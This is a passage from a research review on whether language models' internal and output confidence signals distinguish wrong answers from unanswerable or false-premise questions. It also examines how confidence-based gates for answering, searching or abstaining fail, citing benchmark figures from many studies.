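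The other four models show much the same pattern. The gaps in the table below are differences in average confidence, measured in standard deviations. The last three columns give AUROCs for small classifiers of the same kind, which Wagner trained on either the confidence measures or the hidden states.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Gap, right minus wrong | Gap, wrong minus unanswerable | Confidence predicting correctness | Confidence predicting answerability | Hidden states predicting answerability |
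|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 0.93 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 0.82 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

In three of the five models, confidence was slightly higher on unanswerable questions than on wrong answers, but the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero only for Qwen2.5-3B. The test sets were small, so the AUROCs for confidence are uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

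The probe might have grouped right and wrong answers together because its training labels did so. To check, Wagner trained another version on only right answers and unanswerable questions. This version still placed wrong answers near right ones, and it separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. The grouping therefore comes from the activations and not just the labels.

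### The effect of accuracy on the result

The low AUROCs for confidence partly reflect how little these models know. Let a be the share of answerable questions that a model gets right. When a score separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, its AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a × AUROC(right vs unanswerable) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong vs unanswerable)

Under the same bell-curve assumption, Gemma's averages imply about 0.73 for the first comparison and 0.45 for the second. Weighted by its 28% accuracy, they average 0.53. If the model got 90% of the answerable questions right and its typical confidence for each group stayed the same, the weighted average would be 0.70. Confidence would then appear much better at detecting unanswerable questions, although it would be no better at distinguishing them from questions the model got wrong.

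Results are therefore hard to compare across models of different accuracy or question sets of different difficulty. For a system that has to decide whether to search, comparing confidence on wrong answers with confidence on unanswerable questions is more informative than the overall AUROC.

### Clues in the wording

The AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 may partly reflect differences in topic, rather than an ability to recognise unanswerable questions. A classifier that only counted the words in each question, with no language model, reached 0.87. SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and cover different subjects, so a probe can do well by recognising the topic. For example, a question about the meaning of life uses different words from one about a football score.

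Asking the model directly also worked in some cases. Wagner asked each model whether it could answer the question correctly and used the probability of "yes", a version of the P(IK) measure described earlier. This detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. The problem therefore lies with confidence computed from the answer's token probabilities, not with every signal in a model's output.

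Gemma was asked about its own ability, but its replies were a much better guide to whether a question was answerable than to whether Gemma would get it right. The average probability of "yes" was 0.77 for answerable questions, of which the model got 28% right, and 0.24 for unanswerable ones.

In another test, which went against the general pattern, Wagner asked Gemma factual questions about real countries and about countries with invented names. Ordinary confidence separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model's confidence dropped on names it had never seen. The probe trained on SelfAware reached 0.76 on the same questions. These questions share almost no vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical ones, so the probe must detect something besides familiar words, but it does so much less reliably than its score on SelfAware suggests.

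Models differ in how they handle questions about things that don't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of a nonexistent thing. The model invented an answer 69% of the time. The rates for three comparable small models were 43 to 62 percentage points lower. On ordinary factual questions, the on-device model's confidence was near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, so a confidence threshold could hardly have helped it.

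Wagner also reports strong results for hidden states on questions about the capitals, languages and currencies of less prominent countries, where confidence had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.55. But these questions have answers. The capital of the Comoros, for example, is Moroni. Wagner labels such questions "unknown" because they are outside what the model reliably knows, so the results are about what the model knows, and searching would be the right response.

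### False premises in real questions

CREPE is a harder and more realistic test. Its questions all come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter contain a false premise. Because the questions share a source, their wording offers fewer clues about which ones are flawed. Wagner tested 500 sound questions and 500 with false premises. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

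| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on the confidence measures | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is true | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Word counts, without a language model | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 to 0.70 |
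| Hidden-state probe trained on CREPE | 0.69 to 0.73 |
| Difference between average activations on CREPE | 0.74 to 0.78 |

Confidence is close to useless for identifying questions that have no answer. It does worse than word counts for all five models, though only slightly worse for the largest. Asking the models directly about the premise helped somewhat, except with Qwen2.5-3B, which accepted nearly every premise. Even the better models did not distinguish much between sound questions and those with false premises. Qwen2.5-7B put the probability that a question was sound at 0.93 on average for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false premise.

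Wagner did not separate good answers to sound questions from bad ones, because the forum's questions call for long explanations that are difficult to mark automatically. As the weighted average above shows, confidence could be somewhat higher on good answers than on false premises, and lower on bad answers, and still have an overall AUROC of 0.5. The experiment shows that low confidence does not identify false premises, but it does not show how many false-premise answers a strict cut-off would let through.

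The internal signals also lose most of their strength. The probe trained on SelfAware falls from an AUROC of at least 0.97 to at most 0.70 on CREPE. On a balanced test, an AUROC of 0.66 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%, which agrees well with the F1 of 59% to 62% that Lavi and colleagues found on CREPE using directions from other datasets.

Suppose a system applies the best internal signal, with an AUROC of 0.75, to 100 forum questions, 25 of which have false premises. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches half of the false premises would flag about 12 or 13 of them, along with about 13 sound questions, so about half of the warnings would be false alarms. The system could use such warnings to decide which premises to check, but refusing to answer whenever one appeared would annoy its users.

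### Why a false premise can produce a confident answer

Token probabilities measure how likely each continuation is under the model, given the text so far, which includes the question's premise. In the earlier question about the year of Einstein's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the words "Einstein", "Nobel Prize" and "year" all point to 1921. The model may give that date a probability near 1 because few other dates fit. This probability compares possible years and contains no separate term for whether Einstein won that prize.

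Questions about invented countries have the opposite effect. Nothing in the training data connects a made-up country with any particular capital, so the model spreads its probability over many names and confidence falls. Confidence depends on whether the question leads to one familiar answer, whether or not its premise is true. This also explains why a model's answers to unanswerable questions can have higher confidence than its wrong answers to other questions. For example, a philosophical question often has a standard reply, while a question about an obscure date has dozens of plausible ones.

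The wording of a question can also make a model more likely to accept its premise. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims, using questions that took the claim for granted to five different degrees. At a medium reasoning setting, the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 78.8% at the weakest level of presupposition to 29.6% at the strongest. With reasoning switched on, Qwen 3 32B fell from 78.9% to 52.9%. These figures measure accuracy, not confidence, but the high accuracy at the weakest level shows that models can fail to correct a premise even when they have the relevant fact.

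A model's stated confidence may be a misleading sign of whether a question has an answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four families about real facts, private matters and plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never happened. Stated confidence was highest on the plausible inventions. Its AUROC as a sign of accuracy was between 0.28 and 0.36, so accurate answers tended to have lower stated confidence than inaccurate ones.

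The spread of the token probabilities did much better, with an AUROC of 0.757. The questions were very different from those in CREPE, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Wagner's. The test used made-up names and events, which resemble the invented countries for which token probabilities also worked well, and it included easy general-knowledge questions for comparison. Even here the signal was unreliable, since the models were more confident when writing fabricated citations than real ones.

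### When the question alone cannot settle the matter

A model cannot detect some false premises from the question alone. Mason and Anand give the example of a question asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't.

Let π(r | q) be the probability that a model gives reply r to question q, and suppose we want it to behave correctly with probability at least 1 − ε in either world. This requires

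π(conclusion | q) ≥ 1 − ε and π(abstain | q) ≥ 1 − ε

The two replies are different, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Meeting both conditions would require a total of at least 2 − 2ε, which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. For any such ε, no model that sees only the question can meet both conditions.

The proof assumes the model stays the same while the world changes. In reality, a well-known study would leave traces in the training data, so the model's parameters would differ between the two worlds. The result therefore applies to matters too obscure to have left traces. It doesn't rule out a model detecting that Einstein never won the chemistry prize.

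A system has to search before it can tell whether a question about an obscure matter has an answer. This complicates the scheme in which a probe first classifies questions as answerable or unanswerable and the system then searches only for the answerable ones. Mason and Anand accept that a model with retrieved documents could in principle behave differently in the two worlds, but they argue that training cannot teach it to do so for a given fabrication if nobody can practically check whether that fabrication is true.

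### Comparing several answers

Wagner measured confidence from a single answer. Repeated sampling could reveal doubt that token probabilities miss. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, as if it were certain. The right answer was B. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. This is puzzling because a model that certain would choose D almost every time. The samples probably came from settings that add randomness, so part of the apparent doubt may come from the sampling method.

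Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence on semantic entropy in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on SelfAware and also compared unanswerable questions with wrong answers alone. The table gives AUROCs for the chat versions, where a higher score should indicate an unanswerable question.

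| Score | Unanswerable vs all answerable | Unanswerable vs wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of one answer | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Average improbability of several sampled answers | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Number of hedging words in the answer | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.85, but it could not distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The sampled answers were, if anything, slightly more consistent when the question had no answer. Wagner found the same pattern with a different measure of confidence and models up to five times as large.

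Counting hedging words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" worked better, catching about half of the unanswerable questions while flagging 10% of the answerable ones. Tomani and colleagues conclude that models express the difference between the two kinds of question through their choice of words instead of through probabilities. That may be partly true, but people also hedge when discussing philosophy or matters of taste, and longer answers have room for more hedging words. The count may therefore pick up the same differences in subject that allowed word counts to reach 0.87. Hedging words have not been shown to help with questions that contain false premises, which the models tend to answer fluently.

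A more basic limitation of repeated sampling is that semantic entropy is zero when every sample gives the same wrong answer, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out. A model that wrongly answers "1921" ten times out of ten gets the same score as one that gives the right answer every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found this problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and separated them with an AUROC of only 0.58, while hidden-state probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Misconceptions resemble false premises in that training texts repeat both, so a model can repeat either consistently.

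A question may also be ambiguous because it is missing details. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) identifies two ways the variety of a model's answers can misrepresent how ambiguous a question is. Different readings may lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity, or a single reading may produce several answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. The paper proposes comparing the possible readings directly.

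The first case does not always require abstention, because the question still has a determinate answer if the same answer is right under every reading. The danger is that a model may fill in the missing detail the same way each time. In the earlier prednisone example, a model that always assumed a 10-kilogram dog would recommend 50 milligrams, so its answers would agree perfectly even though the dose would be wrong for most dogs.

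### Larger and more recent models

Wagner's largest model had 14 billion parameters, all the questions were in English, and three of the models ran with reduced numerical precision. Larger models might be better at detecting false premises or reporting uncertainty, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that increasing a model's size hardly improved abstention in their tests of 20 leading models. Further training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. However, a model can fail to abstain even when its confidence is low, so these results do not show whether the overlap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions persists in larger models.

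In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction more directly. They asked 18 models either to answer or to give one of two reasons for not answering: the question has no unique answer, or the answer is beyond the model's ability. The models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, had no search tool. In the part that required factual knowledge, the unanswerable questions came from SelfAware and the answerable ones from two datasets of difficult multi-step questions.

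Let r be the share of unanswerable questions that a model correctly labelled as having no unique answer. Let f be the share that it wrongly gave this label among the answerable questions it failed. The F1 score, adjusted for the different sizes of the two groups, simplifies to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

A model that gave this label every time would have r = f = 1 and an F1 of 67%. The best of the 18 models, GPT-4o, scored 78%, and most others scored between 60% and 75%. Scores around 70% therefore show very little ability to tell the two groups apart, even though the questions come from different datasets and their wording offers clues.

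Models were even worse at recognising their own limits. A model that always cited its own limited ability would again score 67%, and only Claude Sonnet 4 beat that, by less than one point. Gemini 3 Flash scored 29%. Many models gave a wrong answer instead of either label, so the low scores reflect both overconfidence and confusion about the cause.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On mathematical problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more than the standard version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its F1 for recognising its own limits was zero, compared with 85% for the standard version. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained intensively on solvable problems learn to expect a solution, and attribute the failure to the question when they can't find one. Rewarding two smaller models for giving the right reason improved their scores, but on the factual questions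 the better one scored only 54% for recognising its own limits.

Individual mistakes show why the distinction matters for searching. One question asks which phrase someone removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. Models without the answer often called the question vague or unverifiable, although the page's edit history contains the answer. A system that relied on this explanation would ask the user to clarify a clear question when it should search. Another question asks what people who are born deaf hear when they think. The dataset labels it as having no objective answer, but one model replied that it lacked access to current studies. The label is debatable, since a search could find deaf people's own descriptions, which vary but would still make a useful reply.

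## Do models carry one internal signal of confidence or several?

Researchers measure a model's confidence from outside, using token probabilities or the percentages it states. Internally, the model might have a single estimate of its own reliability that determines whether it answers. Experiments that alter the model's activations can test this idea more directly than correlations can. Even with a clear result, a designer would still need to know whether the signal the model relies on is good enough for sound decisions, and whether the model holds useful information that it doesn't rely on.

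### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The strongest evidence for one signal comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, in four phases:

- **Phase 1:** The model picks an answer. The researchers compute its confidence from the probabilities of the options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions.
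- **Phase 2:** The same questions return with abstaining as a fifth option.
- **Phase 3:** The researchers alter one model's activations while it chooses among the five options.
- **Phase 4:** The model has instructions to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold, which varies from 0 to 100%.

In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all questions in Phase 1. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than did the question's difficulty, features of the question's wording and topic, or the question's similarity to text from Wikipedia. On a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any of these.

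The resemblance to Wikipedia, a rough measure of whether a search would find something relevant, had almost no relation to abstention. GPT-4o had no search tool, so what a search might find had no bearing on whether it should abstain. The measure also didn't reflect whether the text contained the answer, and it was zero for the 32% of questions whose lookup failed.

Confidence was the best predictor of abstention tested, but it left much unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 (0 is no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question, and 1 is perfect). The implied cut-off, the confidence at which GPT-4o abstained half the time, is also unclear. Kumaran and colleagues report about 77%, but their coefficients for confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or 56%.

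In Phase 4, GPT-4o's confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on whether it abstained. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more, but the model did not follow the instruction literally. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%, it still abstained about half the time. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

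### Changing confidence inside a model

Phase 3 tested cause and effect in Gemma. For each question, the researchers computed a margin, the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. They then took 25 correctly answered questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, and subtracted the low group's average activations from the high group's to get a direction v. Lavi and colleagues used a similar method.

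Adding a multiple of v to the activations should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should make the model act less confident. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28% of the time with its activations unchanged, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the steps that might produce it, attributed 67.1% of the change to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The larger share is less informative than it seems because Gemma picks the most probable of the five options, so shifting probability from abstaining to the answers is almost the same as abstaining less. The direction v also comes partly from the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin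 group and 0.27 in the low-margin group.

The experiment shows that one direction in Gemma's activations strongly influences whether it answers, but gives weaker evidence that this direction tracks the chance of being right. Between the two extremes, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If its answers to the original 33.5% stayed the same, Gemma got about 51% of the added questions right, so the answers it had been withholding were only slightly worse than the ones it gave.

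### When one variable determines both answer and confidence

Researchers who study perception have a precise model of a single signal. Suppose an observer has to say which of two images has more contrast. The true difference is Δ, but the observer has only a noisy internal version of it:

d = Δ + ε

The sign of d determines the answer, and its size determines the confidence. Under this model, as the true difference grows, confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. This is because a mistake about an obvious difference requires a large error ε, which will usually push d only just past zero.

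In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. This difference shows how strongly the model prefers one answer. The pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that accepts images, on three simple visual tasks and when the model had to recall which of two cities has more people. On harder questions about blurred scenes, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but confidence on wrong answers no longer fell as the images became clearer. The researchers don't know what evidence the model combines in such scenes, so they can't tell whether one variable still determines both the answer and the confidence.

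They then asked Qwen whether to give the user its answer about contrast or abstain. The logit difference predicted this choice with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the physical difference in contrast, which measures the task's external difficulty. Using both gave 0.843, so external difficulty added almost nothing to the logit difference. A simple threshold on the logit difference matched Qwen's choices in 91.6% of cases. That is a close match, although Qwen abstained so often that two unrelated rules with its abstention rate would agree in about 78% of cases.

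The signal therefore largely determined which answers Qwen kept, but the cut-off was far too strict. Qwen was instructed to abstain if its answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct. It abstained on 87.7% of trials, although 91.2% of the answers it withheld were correct. Accuracy on the answers it gave rose from 92.2% to 99.95%, but it withheld about 87% of its correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues chose this wording because the model nearly always abstained under stricter instructions and nearly always answered under looser ones.

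### One score before any answer

Designers could also build a single signal into a system. The score that Chen and colleagues propose for deciding when to search or abstain, and also when to pass a question to a larger model, starts from the probability that the model replies "yes" when asked whether it can answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last layer normally determines the reply. Chen and colleagues also convert the activations at earlier layers and at several tokens of the question into a probability of "yes", and compute a weighted average:

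score = Σ w × P(yes | h)

The weights w fall quickly with distance from the last layer and last token. Under the formula, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight and the layer before it gets 27%. The method needs no training and takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per question.

Chen and colleagues' method predicted whether a model would answer factual questions and mathematical problems correctly, with an average AUROC of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.67 for models with 3.8, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Scores based on a written answer can be more accurate. On TriviaQA, the largest model's AUROC was 0.72 with their method and 0.77 with the probability of its complete answer, which took 2.5 seconds. When the smallest model used the method's score to decide when to search, or when to pass a question to the 8-billion-parameter model, some cut-offs avoided some of these searches or transfers without reducing accuracy.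 Chen and colleagues did not test abstention.

Their work defines a question as "answerable" if the model gets it right, and it treats any ambiguity in the questions as negligible. That is reasonable for datasets with clear answers, but it excludes cases where a system should abstain because no answer exists. Even among questions with answers, a low score only indicates that the model will probably be wrong. An obscure date may call for a search and a difficult sum for a larger model, yet both can have the same score.

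The signal's location also varies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the "yes" probability from the last layer and token had an AUROC of 0.40 for the smallest model and 0.43 for the mid-sized one, so it tended to be higher on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Chen and colleagues used 100 questions with known answers to find a better place to centre the weights, in much earlier layers, which raised the AUROCs to 0.56 and 0.63.

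### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The four-phase study also contains evidence against a single signal. After Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its answer and asked how confident it was. This stated confidence correlated only 0.32 to 0.43 with confidence from token probabilities, and each measure improved predictions of abstention that already used the other. For GPT-4o, predicting abstention from token probabilities and the rival factors gave a pseudo-R² of 0.153. Replacing token probabilities with stated confidence gave 0.148, and using both gave 0.215. Yet stated confidence hardly distinguished GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.546 compared with 0.746 for token probabilities.

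After Kumaran and colleagues removed what the two confidence measures could predict, Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 still predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.77. They don't know what this remaining information is, but they conclude that the two measures each capture only part of an internal state with several dimensions.

A follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), compared stated confidence with token probabilities in eight models, including four that reason at length before answering. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such gap.

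Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever an imprecise estimate falls below a cut-off, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answer without lengthy reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If the remainder held extra information about correctness, it should have predicted both.

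The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Some difference is expected, because the decision comes from the model's own computations while correctness also depends on facts it may not have. But Kumaran also changed how often Gemma abstained by steering along a direction specific to stated confidence.

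Stated confidence may therefore partly measure how readily a model commits to its answer. This matters for search gates such as the one Sah and colleagues built, which used only stated confidence. How readily a model commits can differ from how likely it is to be right, and neither reflects what a search would find.

### Separate features for uncertainty and error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for the difference between uncertainty and correctness in smaller components of a model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features. Only a few of the thousands of possible features are active at a time, so each is easier to study than the original activations.

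Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Patel and colleagues called an answer confident if the entropy across the four options was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest, and left out the middle half. They sorted features by two comparisons. Uncertainty features are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones. Incorrectness features are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. Features that pass both tests form a mixed group. The researchers then suppressed features by setting them to zero. These are the results for Llama:

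| Features | Number found | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 700 | The most damaging single feature lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness | 255 | Almost no effect on accuracy for 68% of the features tested |
| Mixed | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points and cut entropy by 75% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the groups have distinct roles, with uncertainty features being essential, incorrectness features doing nothing and mixed features doing harm. The evidence for such a neat division is weak, because the table compares single features with a selected set. The 55 mixed features were selected because suppressing each one individually lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. When the researchers selected mixed features only for lowering entropy, suppressing 86 of them together reduced accuracy by 10.8 points.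 Of the 160 uncertainty features tested, 63 lowered entropy without reducing accuracy when suppressed individually, and suppressing those 63 together barely changed accuracy.

The incorrectness group is the least well established. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some probably qualified by chance, and suppressing those would have no effect. When they divided answers at the median entropy instead of comparing only the highest and lowest quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group. Most of the others moved to the mixed group.

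The effect on entropy is more convincing. Suppressing the 55 mixed features reduced Llama's average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, while accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Suppressing a similar number of random features barely changed either. Llama can therefore become much more certain without becoming much more accurate.

Three of the mixed features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from output entropy. With abstention based on these features, Llama answered 89.6% of the questions with 66.0% accuracy, compared with 91.2% and 63.7% when it had its own "I don't know" option. A stricter cut-off on the features raised accuracy to 81.3% but reduced the share of questions answered to 52.8%. The features evidently carried information about likely errors that Llama's own abstentions did not reflect well.

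### The untested choice

The abstention experiments show that confidence influences whether a model answers, and in the contrast task one signal nearly determines it. They cannot show how a model chooses among answering, searching and abstaining, because none of them let the model search. Every question also had an answer, although models were told in Phase 2 that some might have no correct option. With only two actions and equal stakes, an accurate estimate of the chance of being right is enough, so these tests never required a second quantity.

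Phase 4 of the four-phase study comes closest to including a search. Its instructions described the fifth option as asking an oracle model for advice, although the models never received any. If the oracle knows every answer, the gain from asking it is 1 − p₀, where p₀ is the chance that the model's own answer is right, so one confidence estimate is enough to determine the gain. The gain from an ordinary search also depends on whether the tool can find the answer. It can find the mayor of a small town but not which founder thought of a company's name, even if the model is equally unsure of both.

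Models hold some of the other information they would need, such as the signs of unanswerable questions that Wagner found in hidden states. To test directly whether they use it, researchers could let a model answer, search or abstain on a mix of questions, including some it knows the answer to, some it could look up and some with no answer. They could then steer its confidence as in Phase 3. If confidence alone controls the choice, the model should respond the same way whenever it is equally confident, whether or not a search could answer the question. If it also uses information about answerability or the search tool, it should still search on the mayor question and abstain on the founder question when its confidence is equally low on both.

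## What goes wrong when one estimate serves all three decisions?

A gate that uses only answer confidence to choose between answering, searching and abstaining can make four kinds of error:

| Question | Answer confidence | What the gate does | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country will win the 2038 World Cup? | Low | Searches, if low confidence triggers a search | Abstain |
| How far did the price of gold fall yesterday? | Low | Abstains, if low confidence triggers abstention | Search |
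| In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | High | Answers "1921" | Correct the premise |
| Who coaches a football club that changed its coach last month? | High | Names the former coach | Search |

Researchers have measured all four errors, mostly in models that decide for themselves when to search. They have shown how common the errors are, but not that a single score causes them.

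### Searching for what has no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so that the wording would reveal less about which were unanswerable than it does in older datasets. For example, they paired "How many eggs do tigers lay?" with a question about how many cubs a tiger has. Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Another model judged the responses, and on unanswerable questions it accepted any reply that withheld a direct answer, including one that corrected the premise or asked for a missing detail.

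Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the average share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones fell to 47.7%. The paper gives that share as 54.7% without search, though the figures for the nine models average 53.6%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the total drop. The table shows the averages for the other eight models.

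| Why there is no answer | Example | Abstained without search (%) | Abstained with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| Average | | 52.7 | 50.2 |

For most models, access to search did little damage to abstention, and none on questions whose answer nobody knows. The larger failure was that, with or without search, the eight models gave a direct answer to about three quarters of the questions with a missing detail, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state.

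Even the drop of 2.5 points is uncertain. The judge disagreed with a human on 16 of 100 responses. It was also instructed to count a response as a failure to abstain if the model expressed doubt but kept searching. This rule could lower scores only when a search tool was available.

The evidence of wasted computation is clearer. Xie and colleagues estimated the computation per correct response by adding the tokens a model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for each search. The average rose from 382 without search to 765 with it. Most models used the most computation when they gave a direct answer to an unanswerable question. When the researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini, its accuracy across answerable and unanswerable questions rose from 57.4% with no searches to 60.9% with up to three, then slipped to 60.1% with up to 19. Correct abstentions fell from 52.3%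 with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

More reasoning did not help o4-mini abstain. Between the low and high reasoning settings, its cost per correct response nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a percentage point, and abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, or about seven questions.

Abstention was much more strongly associated with the retrieved text. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that six models found for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when all the relevant documents supported an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that no answer existed. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the searches returned indicated that there was no answer, probably because people write mostly about what they know.

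However, these groups contain different questions. Many pages explain that a famous unsolved problem is unsolved, and a model may recognise the problem without reading them. Adding ten artificial documents per question, each stating that no answer existed, raised average abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The search tool may have ranked these documents too low for the models to see them often.

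Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the six models that they could abstain raised abstention to 60.2%, and adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in each case. The models could therefore recognise more unanswerable questions than their usual behaviour suggested.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affected how often GPT-4o-mini abstained. The model abstained less often when an unanswerable question followed a series of answerable ones than when the same question followed other unanswerable ones. The earlier questions have no bearing on whether the last one has an answer.

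### Abstaining where a search would have answered

A model with a search tool makes the opposite mistake when it gives up on questions that it could look up.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan found this behaviour in Mistral Small, one of the five commercial models in their audit. They had valid results for 191 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025. The model searched for only 39 of these and got 38 right. Of the 152 it did not search for, it abstained on 90, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong.

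Mistral Small behaved much the same with a search tool as without one. It abstained on 43% of the news questions and got 39% right without the tool, and abstained on 47% and got 42% right with it. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the questions and got 84% and 86% of those right. If searching had worked similarly well for Mistral Small, it could have correctly answered about 75 of the 90 questions on which it abstained. This is a rough estimate, since the vendors' search tools differ and Mistral Small may have searched for the easier questions.

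The audit's instructions included a sentence telling models to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, which may have discouraged searching. GPT-5 mini never received that sentence because of a fault in the test software. Grok 4 Fast received it and still searched for 90% of the questions, so the instruction alone does not explain Mistral Small's behaviour.

Some of the 90 abstentions may not be genuine. Mistral Small wrote a free-text reply of at most 100 tokens, and a second call that did not include the question converted the reply into one of the five options. This call could have converted an incomplete reply into "not enough information". Pathirage and Srijomkwan inferred searches from the structure of each vendor's output and did not check these inferences against the raw responses. They ran each question only once.

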